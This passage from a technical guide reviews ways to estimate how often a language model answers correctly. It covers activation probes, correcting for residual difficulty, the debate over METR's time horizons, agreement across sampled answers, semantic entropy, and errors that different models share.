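Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of difficulty directly in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They recorded each model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads a question, at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything. They then trained probes on these activations. The probes were simple predictors, mostly weighted sums of the activations. The questions covered mathematics and programming. For the mathematics questions, the researchers estimated success rates from 50 answers per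 question for the smaller models and five for GPT-OSS-20B.

One set of AMC competition problems came with difficulties measured on school students. The probes predicted these difficulties with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. They predicted the model's own success rate less well, with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64, partly because success rates from five answers are noisy. Still, probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the student-measured difficulties did.

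GPT-OSS-20B can reason at low, medium or high effort before answering. The researchers took the modal answer of five calls and trained probes to predict whether it would be correct. They report that average AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, which would be bad news for anyone using probes on reasoning models. The results for separate test sets look less alarming:

| Test set | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
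|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 5,000 problems | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| AMC, 2,975 problems | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K, 1,319 problems | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| AIME, 30 problems | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The reported average covers MATH, GSM8K and AIME. At high effort the model missed only two of the 30 AIME problems, so the AUROC for AIME depends entirely on where the probe ranked those two. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The decline on AMC is harder to dismiss, but there was no decline on MATH. The researchers also suggest that a small neural network recovers much of the lost signal at high effort, with an average AUROC of 0.76, but that improvement also comes entirely from AIME. The network did worse than the simple probe on MATH and GSM8K.

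How well a probe transferred to other questions depended on its training set. At low effort, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.71 on GSM8K, not far below the 0.76 of a probe trained on GSM8K itself. But the GSM8K probe had an AUROC of only 0.66 on MATH, compared with 0.85 for the MATH probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test transfer from mathematics to programming. They adjusted the probes' outputs to act as probabilities but evaluated them only by AUROC and rank correlation, so it is unknown how well calibrated those probabilities are.

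Probes also require access to the model's internals, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. The probes in the table predict whether the most common answer from five calls is correct, so their output isn't a baseline for a single call. A predictor based only on the words in the question had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78 on MATH, so the activations add less than a reader might assume from the probes' 0.85. For a closed model, demand scores are the best-supported of the four methods because they have calibration results on new benchmarks.

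### From a typical question to the average question

Suppose the success curve gives a probability of 0.80 at a question's predicted difficulty. If the curve is based on actual difficulty, 0.80 is the success rate for a question exactly as hard as predicted. Questions with the same prediction will vary in actual difficulty, so the baseline probability should be the average success rate over all of them.

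The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Let η be the log-odds for the typical question, so that its probability is σ(η). Suppose residual difficulty shifts the log-odds of individual questions by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The average probability is then

P = E[σ(η + sε)], where ε is a standard normal variable

For a typical probability of 0.80, η = ln 4 = 1.386. With s = 2, a question one standard deviation easier than predicted has log-odds of 3.386 and a success rate of 0.97, while one that is one standard deviation harder has log-odds of −0.614 and a success rate of 0.35. Because no probability can exceed 1, the success rate rises by only 0.17 for the easier question but falls by 0.45 for the harder one, so the average must be below 0.80.

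This average has no exact formula, but the logistic curve is very close in shape to Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, which gives a good approximation:

1. Replace σ(x) with Φ(λx). The two curves have the same slope at zero if λ² = π/8.
2. Φ(λη + λsε) is the probability that another standard normal variable Z is at most λη + λsε, or equivalently that Z − λsε is at most λη.
3. Z − λsε is normal with variance 1 + λ²s², so averaging over ε gives Φ(λη / √(1 + λ²s²)).
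4. Changing Φ back to σ gives

P ≈ σ(η / √(1 + πs²/8))

With s = 2, the square root is 1.60, so the log-odds fall from 1.386 to 0.865 and the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.70. Numerical integration also gives 0.70.

| Typical question | Average, s = 1 | Average, s = 2 | Average, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

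Averaging moves probabilities toward 0.50. If the curve has a floor or ceiling, the formula applies only to its logistic part. On a four-option question with a floor of 0.25 and a logistic part of 0.80, the typical probability is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.85. Averaging with s = 2 lowers the logistic part to 0.70, so the averaged probability is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.78.

### The dispute over METR's 80% horizons

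Users of the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether to apply this correction to METR's time-based curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted there, fits a Bayesian model in which a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, plus a random residual. The residual had a standard deviation of 1.51 on the model's difficulty scale. A task one standard deviation harder than expected is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long, and a task two standard deviations harder is as hard as a typical task about 23 times as long.

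With so much residual difficulty, the 80% horizon for typical tasks is very different from the one for the average over tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis estimated 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for the average, while METR had published 15 minutes. The author concluded that METR's curve describes typical tasks and that its 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The 50% horizons aren't affected, because averaging leaves a probability of 0.50 unchanged.

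METR's staff replied that their curve is closer to the average. They fit it to all attempts at tasks of a given length, easy and hard, without estimating how hard a typical task of that length is. For the newest model at the time, the reanalysis gave 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for the average, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, added that a model that explicitly estimates residual difficulty has to average over it afterwards, whereas the shape of METR's curve already reflects the spread in difficulty.

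The author conceded that it was wrong to say METR's method describes typical tasks, but doubted that it gives the average either, because no step in it averages over the residuals. METR has the better argument. If a model succeeds in 70% of its attempts at one-hour tasks, the fit pulls the curve towards 0.70 at one hour, whatever mixture of easy and hard tasks produced that figure. Fitting to the whole set of tasks therefore averages over the residuals without a separate step. A logistic curve can represent the result because the approximation above only divides η by a constant. This gives another logistic curve with a shallower slope, which the fit can choose.

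Barry suspects that the remaining gap, between 5 and 42 minutes, arises because the reanalysis counts noise in the task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Many of the lengths are researchers' estimates, and according to Barry only about five of the 30 longest tasks had been timed with people. Barry's Bayesian model treats timed and estimated tasks separately and defines the horizon for timed tasks only. For recent models, it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The reanalysis's author also expected the gap between typical and average to shrink in a model that allowed for uncertain task lengths.

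METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the note that compared different curves, estimates that correcting for noisy task lengths would raise 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, though any increase from 0 to 50% is plausible. None of these corrections justifies cutting METR's figures by a factor of ten.

The right amount of averaging for a new task depends on how you measure its difficulty. If you only have a rough guess of the task's length, s should include the error of such guesses, because it makes the success rate less certain, but most of that error should be left out if you have timed several people on the task.

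### When to average

Averaging over residual difficulty is therefore appropriate only when the fitted model estimated it separately. A curve fitted directly to human times, ratings or predicted difficulties already gives a probability averaged over questions with the same measurement, as do probes trained on right and wrong answers and Zhou and colleagues' random forests. Averaging again would count the spread twice and, with s = 2, would lower a correct probability of 0.70 to 0.63.

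The correction is necessary when one fits a curve using each question's own difficulty, as in standard item response theory, and then plugs in a predicted difficulty for a new question. To estimate s, one can predict the difficulties of questions not used to train the predictor and compare them with the fitted values. The standard deviation of the errors, multiplied by the slope of the curve, is s. For example, a standard deviation of 1 and a slope of 2 give s = 2. Any consistent bias, like that in the ENEM ratings, has to be subtracted first because the formula assumes that the errors average zero.

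An estimate of s from familiar questions will probably be too small for unfamiliar ones. For example, if predictions are less accurate for local history than for the benchmark questions used to estimate s, the corrected probability will still be too extreme.

### The same number for every answer

In the example with s = 2, the success rates on individual questions vary enough around the average of 0.70 to produce a grouping loss of about 0.08. Only a better measure of difficulty or evidence about the particular question can reduce this loss.

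The baseline doesn't distinguish between different answers to the same question. If it is 0.70 for the historian's question, then 1867 and 1876 both get 0.70, but the two dates can't both be right, so their probabilities can't add up to 1.4. The 0.70 is the probability that a call will return the correct date, and the historian can update it after seeing the answers. To choose between 1867 and 1876, the historian needs evidence that differs between the two dates, such as how often the model gives each one.

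## Sampling repeated answers and measuring their agreement

To choose between 1867 and 1876, the historian can ask the model several more times and count how often each date appears. Researchers first used this method to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions to each problem and kept the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also found that accuracy was higher on questions where more answers matched, and suggested using the share of matching answers as a measure of uncertainty. Later researchers used that share as a confidence score.

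### Collecting and counting the answers

The first step is to fix the prompt and the sampling settings. Every call should use the same wording and order of options, because otherwise the agreement count will reflect changes in the prompt as well as the model's random variation. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models choose words such as "likely", kept the instructions identical across all ten repetitions of a scenario for this reason.

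Agreement depends on the sampling temperature as well as on the model and the question. A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens, so agreement usually rises. Published studies have used temperatures from 0.4 to 1. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, found that majority voting was often most accurate at a temperature near 1 with many samples and at a lower one with few. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tried 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and saw no significant difference in their calibration results. A sensible default is the temperature at which people will use the model, because agreement then estimates how likely the next call is to return the same answer.

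Next, one draws k answers in separate calls, because a model asked again in the same conversation may copy its first answer. Software then extracts the final answer from each text. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is". This works only if the model keeps to the format, and Zollo and colleagues had to leave three of their nine models out of the free-form questions because those models didn't. After that, one groups equivalent answers. Exact matching is enough for numbers and option letters, but free text needs a more careful rule.

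Some outputs contain no readable answer, and how one counts them can change the measured agreement a lot. Suppose ten calls return 1867 six times, 1876 once and three outputs that break off before giving a date. Discarding the three gives 1867 a share of 6/7, or 0.86, while counting them as non-matching gives 0.60. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, discarded badly formatted outputs, and fewer than 1% of their questions had no valid output at all. Discarding is fine if failures are rare and random, but if a model reaches its output limit more often on hard questions, it also removes evidence of difficulty. Counting failures as non-matching is better when someone will rely on the next call, since that call may fail too.

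The final step is to count one vote per sampled answer, breaking ties at random, and compute a score. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability of its text and got 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for a plain count. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than the plain count after correcting for the number of tests.

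### Three scores for the same ten answers

Suppose the historian's ten calls return 1867 six times, 1876 three times and 1868 once. In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to turn such counts into a score. The simplest is the modal share, the share of samples that give the most common answer, which is 0.6 here. The second is the gap between the shares of the two most common answers, which is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

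The third uses entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. With m different answers whose shares are p_i, the score is

1 − H / log m, where H = −Σ p_i · log p_i

For the historian's answers, H is 0.898 and log 3 is 1.099, so the score is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. If all ten answers match, the formula divides zero by zero, so one has to set the score to 1 by hand.

| Votes | Modal share | Gap | Entropy score |
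|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The modal share is the same in the first three rows, so it doesn't distinguish one strong rival from four stray answers, but the other two scores do. However, the entropy score divides by the logarithm of the number of different answers, so it can rise even when the answers are more spread out. For example, moving one vote from the runner-up to a new answer raises the score from 0.03 to 0.18.

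Only the modal share can be read directly as a probability. It estimates how likely the next call is to return the most common answer, which is different from the probability that the answer is correct.

### Grouping free text by meaning

If the historian asks why the line closed, ten answers may come in ten different wordings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. It measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings:

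1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with one member of every existing group. A smaller language model judges whether each of the two answers entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. If the entailment holds in both directions, the answer joins the group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the texts in each group c to get P(c), and compute SE = −Σ P(c) · log P(c).

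The second step includes the question in each comparison, because "Paris" alone is not a statement. In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy, which is higher when the answers disagree more, is 0.94 if all three count as different and 0.33 if the first two are grouped. The entailment judgements were checked against 300 hand-labelled outputs and were right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

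Many providers don't reveal the probabilities of texts, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues added a version of semantic entropy that replaces P(c) with the share of samples in each group (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024). They sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and graded a separate answer drawn at temperature 0.1. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings and 0.70 for P(True). The count-based version did about as well as the original.

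Requiring entailment in both directions can be too strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when a television service was launched, some answers gave "1 October 1998" and others only "1998". The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. Asking specifically for the year could help avoid this problem when a historian doesn't need the full date.

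Some ways of grouping answers take less computation than entailment. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), for example, uses distances between embeddings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared both approaches with groupings made by a person, and neither was best on every measure. For short factual answers, the choice of method may hardly matter. Zollo and colleagues replaced entailment with plain text matching on three question-answering datasets and found no significant difference in their results. Once the answers are grouped, the share of samples in the largest group serves as the modal share for free text.

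### Eleven models on nine datasets

Lyu and colleagues tested the three scores on eleven models, using four sets of mathematics word problems, three of multi-step reasoning questions, one of planning tasks for a kitchen robot and one of puzzles about family relationships. They sampled 40 answers per question at temperature 0.4 with each of five prompt styles. They compared the scores with token probabilities, P(True) and the model's stated confidence for Codex, but only with stated confidence for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and only with token probabilities for the open models.

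The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column, added for comparison, shows the score from using a model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every one of its answers. It is calculated from the accuracies that Lyu and colleagues published for eight of the models.

| Model | Modal share | Gap | Entropy score | Best other method | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
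| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.179 | 0.186 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271 | 0.193 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154 | 0.120 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.232 | 0.235 | 0.241 | 0.474 | 0.250 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.204 | 0.211 | 0.222 | 0.389 | 0.244 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.252 | 0.198 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.324 | 0.229 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.216 | 0.215 | 0.220 | 0.384 | 0.243 |
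| Olmo-7B | 0.202 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.514 | – |
| Olmo-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.239 | 0.246 | 0.250 | 0.478 | – |
| Olmo-7B, also trained on human preferences | 0.268 | 0.259 | 0.253 | 0.523 | – |

All three scores beat the other methods for every model, and the difference was statistically significant except for the entropy score on Codex. But the other methods were weak. Most of their Brier scores for the open models are far above 0.25, the score for a constant confidence of 0.5. The modal share is clearly better than a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy for six of the eight models, about level with it for GPT-4 and worse for GPT-3.5-turbo. For those last two models, agreement shouldn't be read directly as a probability, but it is still useful because the constant requires a labelled set and can't rank answers.

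The scores behind these averages also differ widely between datasets. The share of GPT-4's samples that gave its most common answer had a Brier score of 0.010 on one set of word problems and 0.443 on the family puzzles, where the samples must often have agreed on a wrong answer.

Lyu and colleagues drew four further conclusions:

- **More samples help, but only up to a point.** With GPT-3.5-turbo, Brier scores improved on three of the four datasets tested. Three to five samples gave much of the benefit, and the scores levelled off after 15 to 20.
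- **Larger models do better.** From LLaMA-7B to LLaMA-70B, the modal share's Brier score fell from 0.232 to 0.154. Higher accuracy accounts for part of this, but the advantage over the constant also grew, from 0.018 to 0.044.
- **Explaining before answering helps most larger models.** It also made no clear difference for LLaMA-7B and the Olmo models. Here too, accuracy complicates the comparison. One style of explanation raised LLaMA-70B's accuracy from 58% to 82%, which would lower the constant's Brier score from 0.244 to 0.148 without any improvement in calibration. Lyu and colleagues report similar trends in ECE, however, so accuracy is probably not the whole explanation.
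- **Instruction tuning makes the scores worse.** This is further training to follow instructions, and the evidence is two pairs of models. For Mistral, lower accuracy could account for nearly half of the change.

They recommend the modal share for models not trained on human preferences, and the gap or the entropy score for models that are. But the modal share and the gap never differ by more than about 0.02, so the choice between them matters little.

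These models are now old, and agreement looks less impressive in reasoning models. Del and colleagues tested three of them on 17 tasks and measured AUROC:

| Score | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one call | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Modal share, two calls | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Modal share, eight calls | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over eight calls | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
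| Average of both scores, two calls | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

With two calls, the modal share can only be 0.5 or 1, which leaves many ties. Stated confidence did slightly better than agreement even with eight calls, but much worse in Lyu and colleagues' comparison. Both results can be right, because a stated confidence that is always too high can have a good AUROC but a poor Brier score. Averaging stated confidence and agreement after two calls worked better than using either one after eight.

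### How far off a small sample can be

If a model returns 1867 in a share s of all possible calls, the share of 1867 in k independent calls has a standard error of

√( s(1 − s) / k )

At s = 0.7, this is 0.14 for ten calls, 0.07 for 40 and 0.05 for 100. With ten calls, the historian has about a 30% chance of seeing 1867 either at most five times or at least nine times. Even ten identical answers leave considerable doubt about s, because a model that returned 1867 only 74% of the time would still produce ten in a row about once in 20 tries.

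The gap is noisier than the share. Li and colleagues suggest treating the leading answer as the model's most likely answer once the gap exceeds 1.16/√k, or 0.37 for ten calls. Their derivation assumes that the counts of the top two answers vary independently. But when only two answers occur, a higher count for one means a lower count for the other, so the threshold at the same 5% level should be 1.64/√k, or 0.52 for ten calls. The historian's gap of 0.3 is below both thresholds. If 1867 and 1876 were equally likely, 1867 would still get at least six of their nine votes about a quarter of the time.

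### Why the modal share is too high on average

The modal share is also biased upward, because one picks the winning answer after seeing the votes. Suppose a model returns 1867 and 1876 equally often, and the historian makes two calls. The answers match half the time, giving a modal share of 1, and differ the other half, giving 0.5. The average modal share is therefore 0.75, although each date's true share is only 0.5.

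| True shares of two answers | Average modal share, 2 calls | 10 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The bias is largest where the model's answers are most evenly split, so its answers to those questions appear more consistent than they are. The bias also depends on the number of calls, so a modal share of 0.8 from five calls isn't comparable with 0.8 from 50.

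Zollo and colleagues avoid the bias by choosing the answer before counting. They draw one answer, called the anchor, and then k − 1 further answers, called probes. The score is the share of probes that match the anchor:

ŝ = (number of matching probes) / (k − 1)

Each probe matches the anchor with probability s, the anchor's true share, so the score equals s on average. In the two-call example, the single probe matches half the time, so the score averages 0.5. The anchor should not be counted as a match with itself, because that would raise the average score from s to s + (1 − s)/k, where k is the number of answers including the anchor. With ten answers, for example, an average of 0.70 would become 0.73.

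If the historian's first call returned 1867, five of the other nine answers match it and the score is 0.56, but if it returned 1868, none match and the score is 0. The score therefore measures what share of the other answers agree with the anchor, which may not be the most common answer. Sampling the anchor at a lower temperature makes an unusual answer less likely.

A historian who wants to use the most common answer can split the calls instead. With 20 calls, the historian picks the most common date from the first ten and measures its share in the second ten. That estimate has no upward bias, but its standard error is that of ten calls rather than 20.

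## When agreement goes with correctness and when it does not

Suppose the historian makes 10,000 calls and the model returns 1867 in 60% of them. The sampling error is only about one percentage point, but the historian still can't tell how often a date with 60% agreement is right. That depends on whether the model's mistakes change from call to call or stay the same.

### Equal accuracy, different agreement

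Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, contrasts two extreme cases for yes/no questions. In the first, the model always answers some questions correctly and always gets the others wrong. In the second, every call on every question has the same chance of being correct. With an accuracy of 0.7, the two cases look like this:

| | 70% of questions always right, 30% always wrong | Every call has a 0.7 chance |
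|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one call | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| How often two calls agree | 100% | 58% |
| Share of agreed answers that are correct | 70% | 84% |
| Accuracy of three votes | 0.70 | 0.784 |

The 58% is the chance that both calls are right, 0.7² = 0.49, plus the chance that both are wrong, 0.3² = 0.09. For a question with success rate q, a majority vote over three calls is correct with probability 3q² − 2q³, which is 0.784 at q = 0.7 but equals q when q is 0 or 1. So the model with perfect agreement gains nothing from voting, and its agreed answers are less reliable than the other model's.

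If a model answers a yes/no question correctly with probability q, two independent calls disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is the same for q = 0.9 as for q = 0.1. Without an answer key, agreement across any number of calls therefore cannot show whether the model nearly always gets the question right or nearly always gets it wrong.

### What pairs of scored calls reveal

With a labelled set, two calls per question are enough to estimate how much the success rate q varies across questions. Let μ be the share of calls that are correct and ν the share of questions on which both calls are correct. If the calls are independent, ν is the average of q² over the questions, so ν − μ² is the variance of q. In the table's first case ν is 0.70, the highest value possible when μ is 0.70, and in the second it is 0.49, the lowest.

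Suppose μ = 0.7 and ν = 0.6. Both calls are then right on 60% of questions, both are wrong on 20%, and they disagree on the remaining 20%. The accuracy of three votes is 3ν − 2E[q³], and two calls don't reveal the average of q³. But they do limit it. For example, q(q − a)² can't be negative, and averaging it over the questions with a = ν/μ shows that E[q³] is at least ν²/μ. Liu uses this and a similar inequality to derive

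ν + 2(μ − ν)² / (1 − μ) ≤ three-vote accuracy ≤ 3ν − 2ν² / μ

Here the limits are 0.667 and 0.771, so voting could lower accuracy by 3 points or raise it by 7. The lower limit applies if the model is always right on 55% of the questions and right a third of the time on the others. The upper limit applies if the model is never right on 18% of the questions and right 86% of the time on the rest. With unlimited votes, the range widens to 0.5 to 0.9, because each question's result then depends only on whether its success rate is above or below one half.

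A majority vote over three calls is always more accurate than one call if, when each question is asked twice, one right and one wrong answer is more than twice as common as two wrong answers. The vote can't raise or lower accuracy by more than half the rate at which two calls disagree.

Liu tested this on two yes/no tasks with small models from 2024 and 2025. Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0.2 came very close to the first extreme. On 8,192 questions about whether a sentence answers a given question, two calls to the model were both right 6,869 times, both wrong 1,272 times, and disagreed 51 times. The calls agreed on 99.4% of the questions, but 16% of the agreed answers were wrong. Voting over five calls was no more accurate than using one.

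A setting with a larger gain from voting isn't always more accurate either. On the other task, which asks whether two questions are duplicates, raising Llama 3.1-8B's temperature from 0.2 to 2 increased the five-vote gain from about zero to 2.6 points. But single-call accuracy fell from 65.3% to 60.2%, so five votes at the high temperature were still less accurate than one call at the low one. In another test, Phi-4-mini gained 4.7 points from three votes when Liu varied the wording of the question at random, reaching 81.2%, but a single call with one direct wording scored 84.3% on the same questions.

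All this assumes the calls are independent. If a server returns a saved copy of an earlier answer, the two calls will agree whatever the true success rate is.

### 265,000 answers to hard questions

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how well agreement predicts correctness on much harder material. Fifty-three students on a graduate computer science course collected 50 answers per question at temperature 1 from gpt-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, where each has four options, and from AIME, where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

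Each student compared two models or two prompts on the same questions. The table gives the mean agreement, how often the most common answer was correct, and the rank correlation between agreement and whether that answer was correct.

| Model and comparison | GPQA agreement | GPQA correct | GPQA correlation | AIME agreement | AIME correct | AIME correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano, against mini | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
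| mini, against nano | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| mini, direct answer | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| mini, step by step | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| mini, against gpt-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| gpt-4.1, against mini | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

All twelve correlations are positive, but none exceeds 0.59. Because correctness has only two values, even perfect separation of correct from incorrect answers would give a correlation of only about 0.87 if half the answers were correct. Step-by-step reasoning clearly made mini more accurate, but its effect on the correlation was borderline on GPQA and indistinguishable from zero on AIME.

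Agreement predicts correctness better on AIME than on GPQA, probably because wrong answers on AIME can be spread over about a thousand values. GPQA questions have only three wrong options, so wrong answers often match.

Lucky guesses are another problem with multiple choice. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* gives the example of Gemma-3-12B, which answered 38.6% of GPQA questions correctly. If the model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the four options, it knows the answer to 18% of the questions, and more than half of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Nothing in the model's output can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so under this assumption no confidence score could have an AUROC above 0.735. Agreement across samples had an AUROC of 0.605.

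Ding found that accepting only answers with high agreement hardly reduced gpt-4.1's error rate on GPQA. Its modal answer was wrong in 52% of all results. Agreement was at least 0.8 in 77% of the results, and the modal answer was wrong in 48% of those (95% confidence interval 40 to 56%). On the same questions, the mini model reached 0.8 less often, and its error rate above that threshold was 36%. When mini reasoned step by step, the threshold cut its error rate from 42% to 28%. The nano model's error rate above the threshold was 50%, slightly worse than gpt-4.1's, but only half of its results reached the threshold.

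Ding suggests that training on human preferences may concentrate a model's answers without making them more accurate, but didn't test this.

The 48% is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions or the times of the calls. Some GPQA answer keys also look wrong, so a few answers marked wrong may be correct. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions, recording the model versions and collecting 20 answers each. Again gpt-4.1 had higher agreement than mini (0.89 against 0.82), and both got 48% right. The correlation was also lower for gpt-4.1 (0.35 against 0.41), but a gap that small could easily be chance. There is good evidence that gpt-4.1 was more consistent than mini without being more accurate, but not that the 48% would hold elsewhere.

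Sending questions with low agreement to a more expensive model may not improve accuracy. In Ding's simulation on GPQA, such routing reached an accuracy of at most 0.36, compared with 0.34 for random routing. Using mini for every question gave 0.40, while using gpt-4.1, the more expensive model, for every question gave 0.33. Low agreement did identify harder questions, but gpt-4.1 was no better at them.

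Ding also tested agreement, the model's stated confidence and P(True) as predictors of correctness on 50 GPQA questions answered by mini. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Fifty questions are too few to establish which measure is best.

### Errors that survive a new prompt

A confident error is a wrong answer on which most of the samples agree. Several students often ran the same question, so Ding could check whether these errors were specific to one student's prompt. Gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for at least one student on half of the GPQA questions, and for every student who ran the question on 28%, so rewording the prompt would not have exposed many of these errors.

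The answer a model gives most often can depend on the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions twice and collected 50 answers for each order. If a model's agreement reflects what the options say, its most common answer should keep the same content when the letters change. It did so across the orders on only 35% of the questions for mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. Both models also avoided the letter D, choosing it about 15% of the time whichever option it labelled.

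Mini's accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29 after the answer options were shuffled, and gpt-4.1's fell from 0.46 to 0.39. The models may have memorized some questions in their published order, but with only 48 questions, much of the drop could be chance. A preference for certain letters doesn't explain the drop well, because each letter was correct for 12 of the questions before shuffling. Shuffling is still an easy precaution, because if the modal answer follows the letter instead of the content, agreement on it is weak evidence that it is right.

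### Errors that different models share

The historian could also ask another company's model the question. But if a popular local history website swaps the last two digits of the date, both models may have learned the same mistake.

Ding tested for this by collecting ten answers per question from three Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The comparison with gpt-4.1 covered 46 GPQA questions:

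| Model compared with gpt-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Share | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The chance figures allow for each model's preference for certain letters. The excess over chance is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Agreement on the shared errors was high for both companies' models, and all four models got six of the 46 questions wrong. Errors in the answer keys would produce the same pattern, and the numbers are small.

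Larger studies have found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting because the best model was picked after the results were known and many of the voting models were weaker.

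In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the models estimated quantities, such as rough magnitudes, instead of choosing options. The errors of different models correlated at 0.59. For k answers whose errors have a correlation r, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Thirty answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent answers. Thirty repeated answers from the same model, with a correlation of 0.91, were worth only 1.1. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspicious answer keys changed the average shared error by only about 5%, so faulty keys weren't the main reason for the shared error.

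How much does it help to choose a second model from a different family? If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

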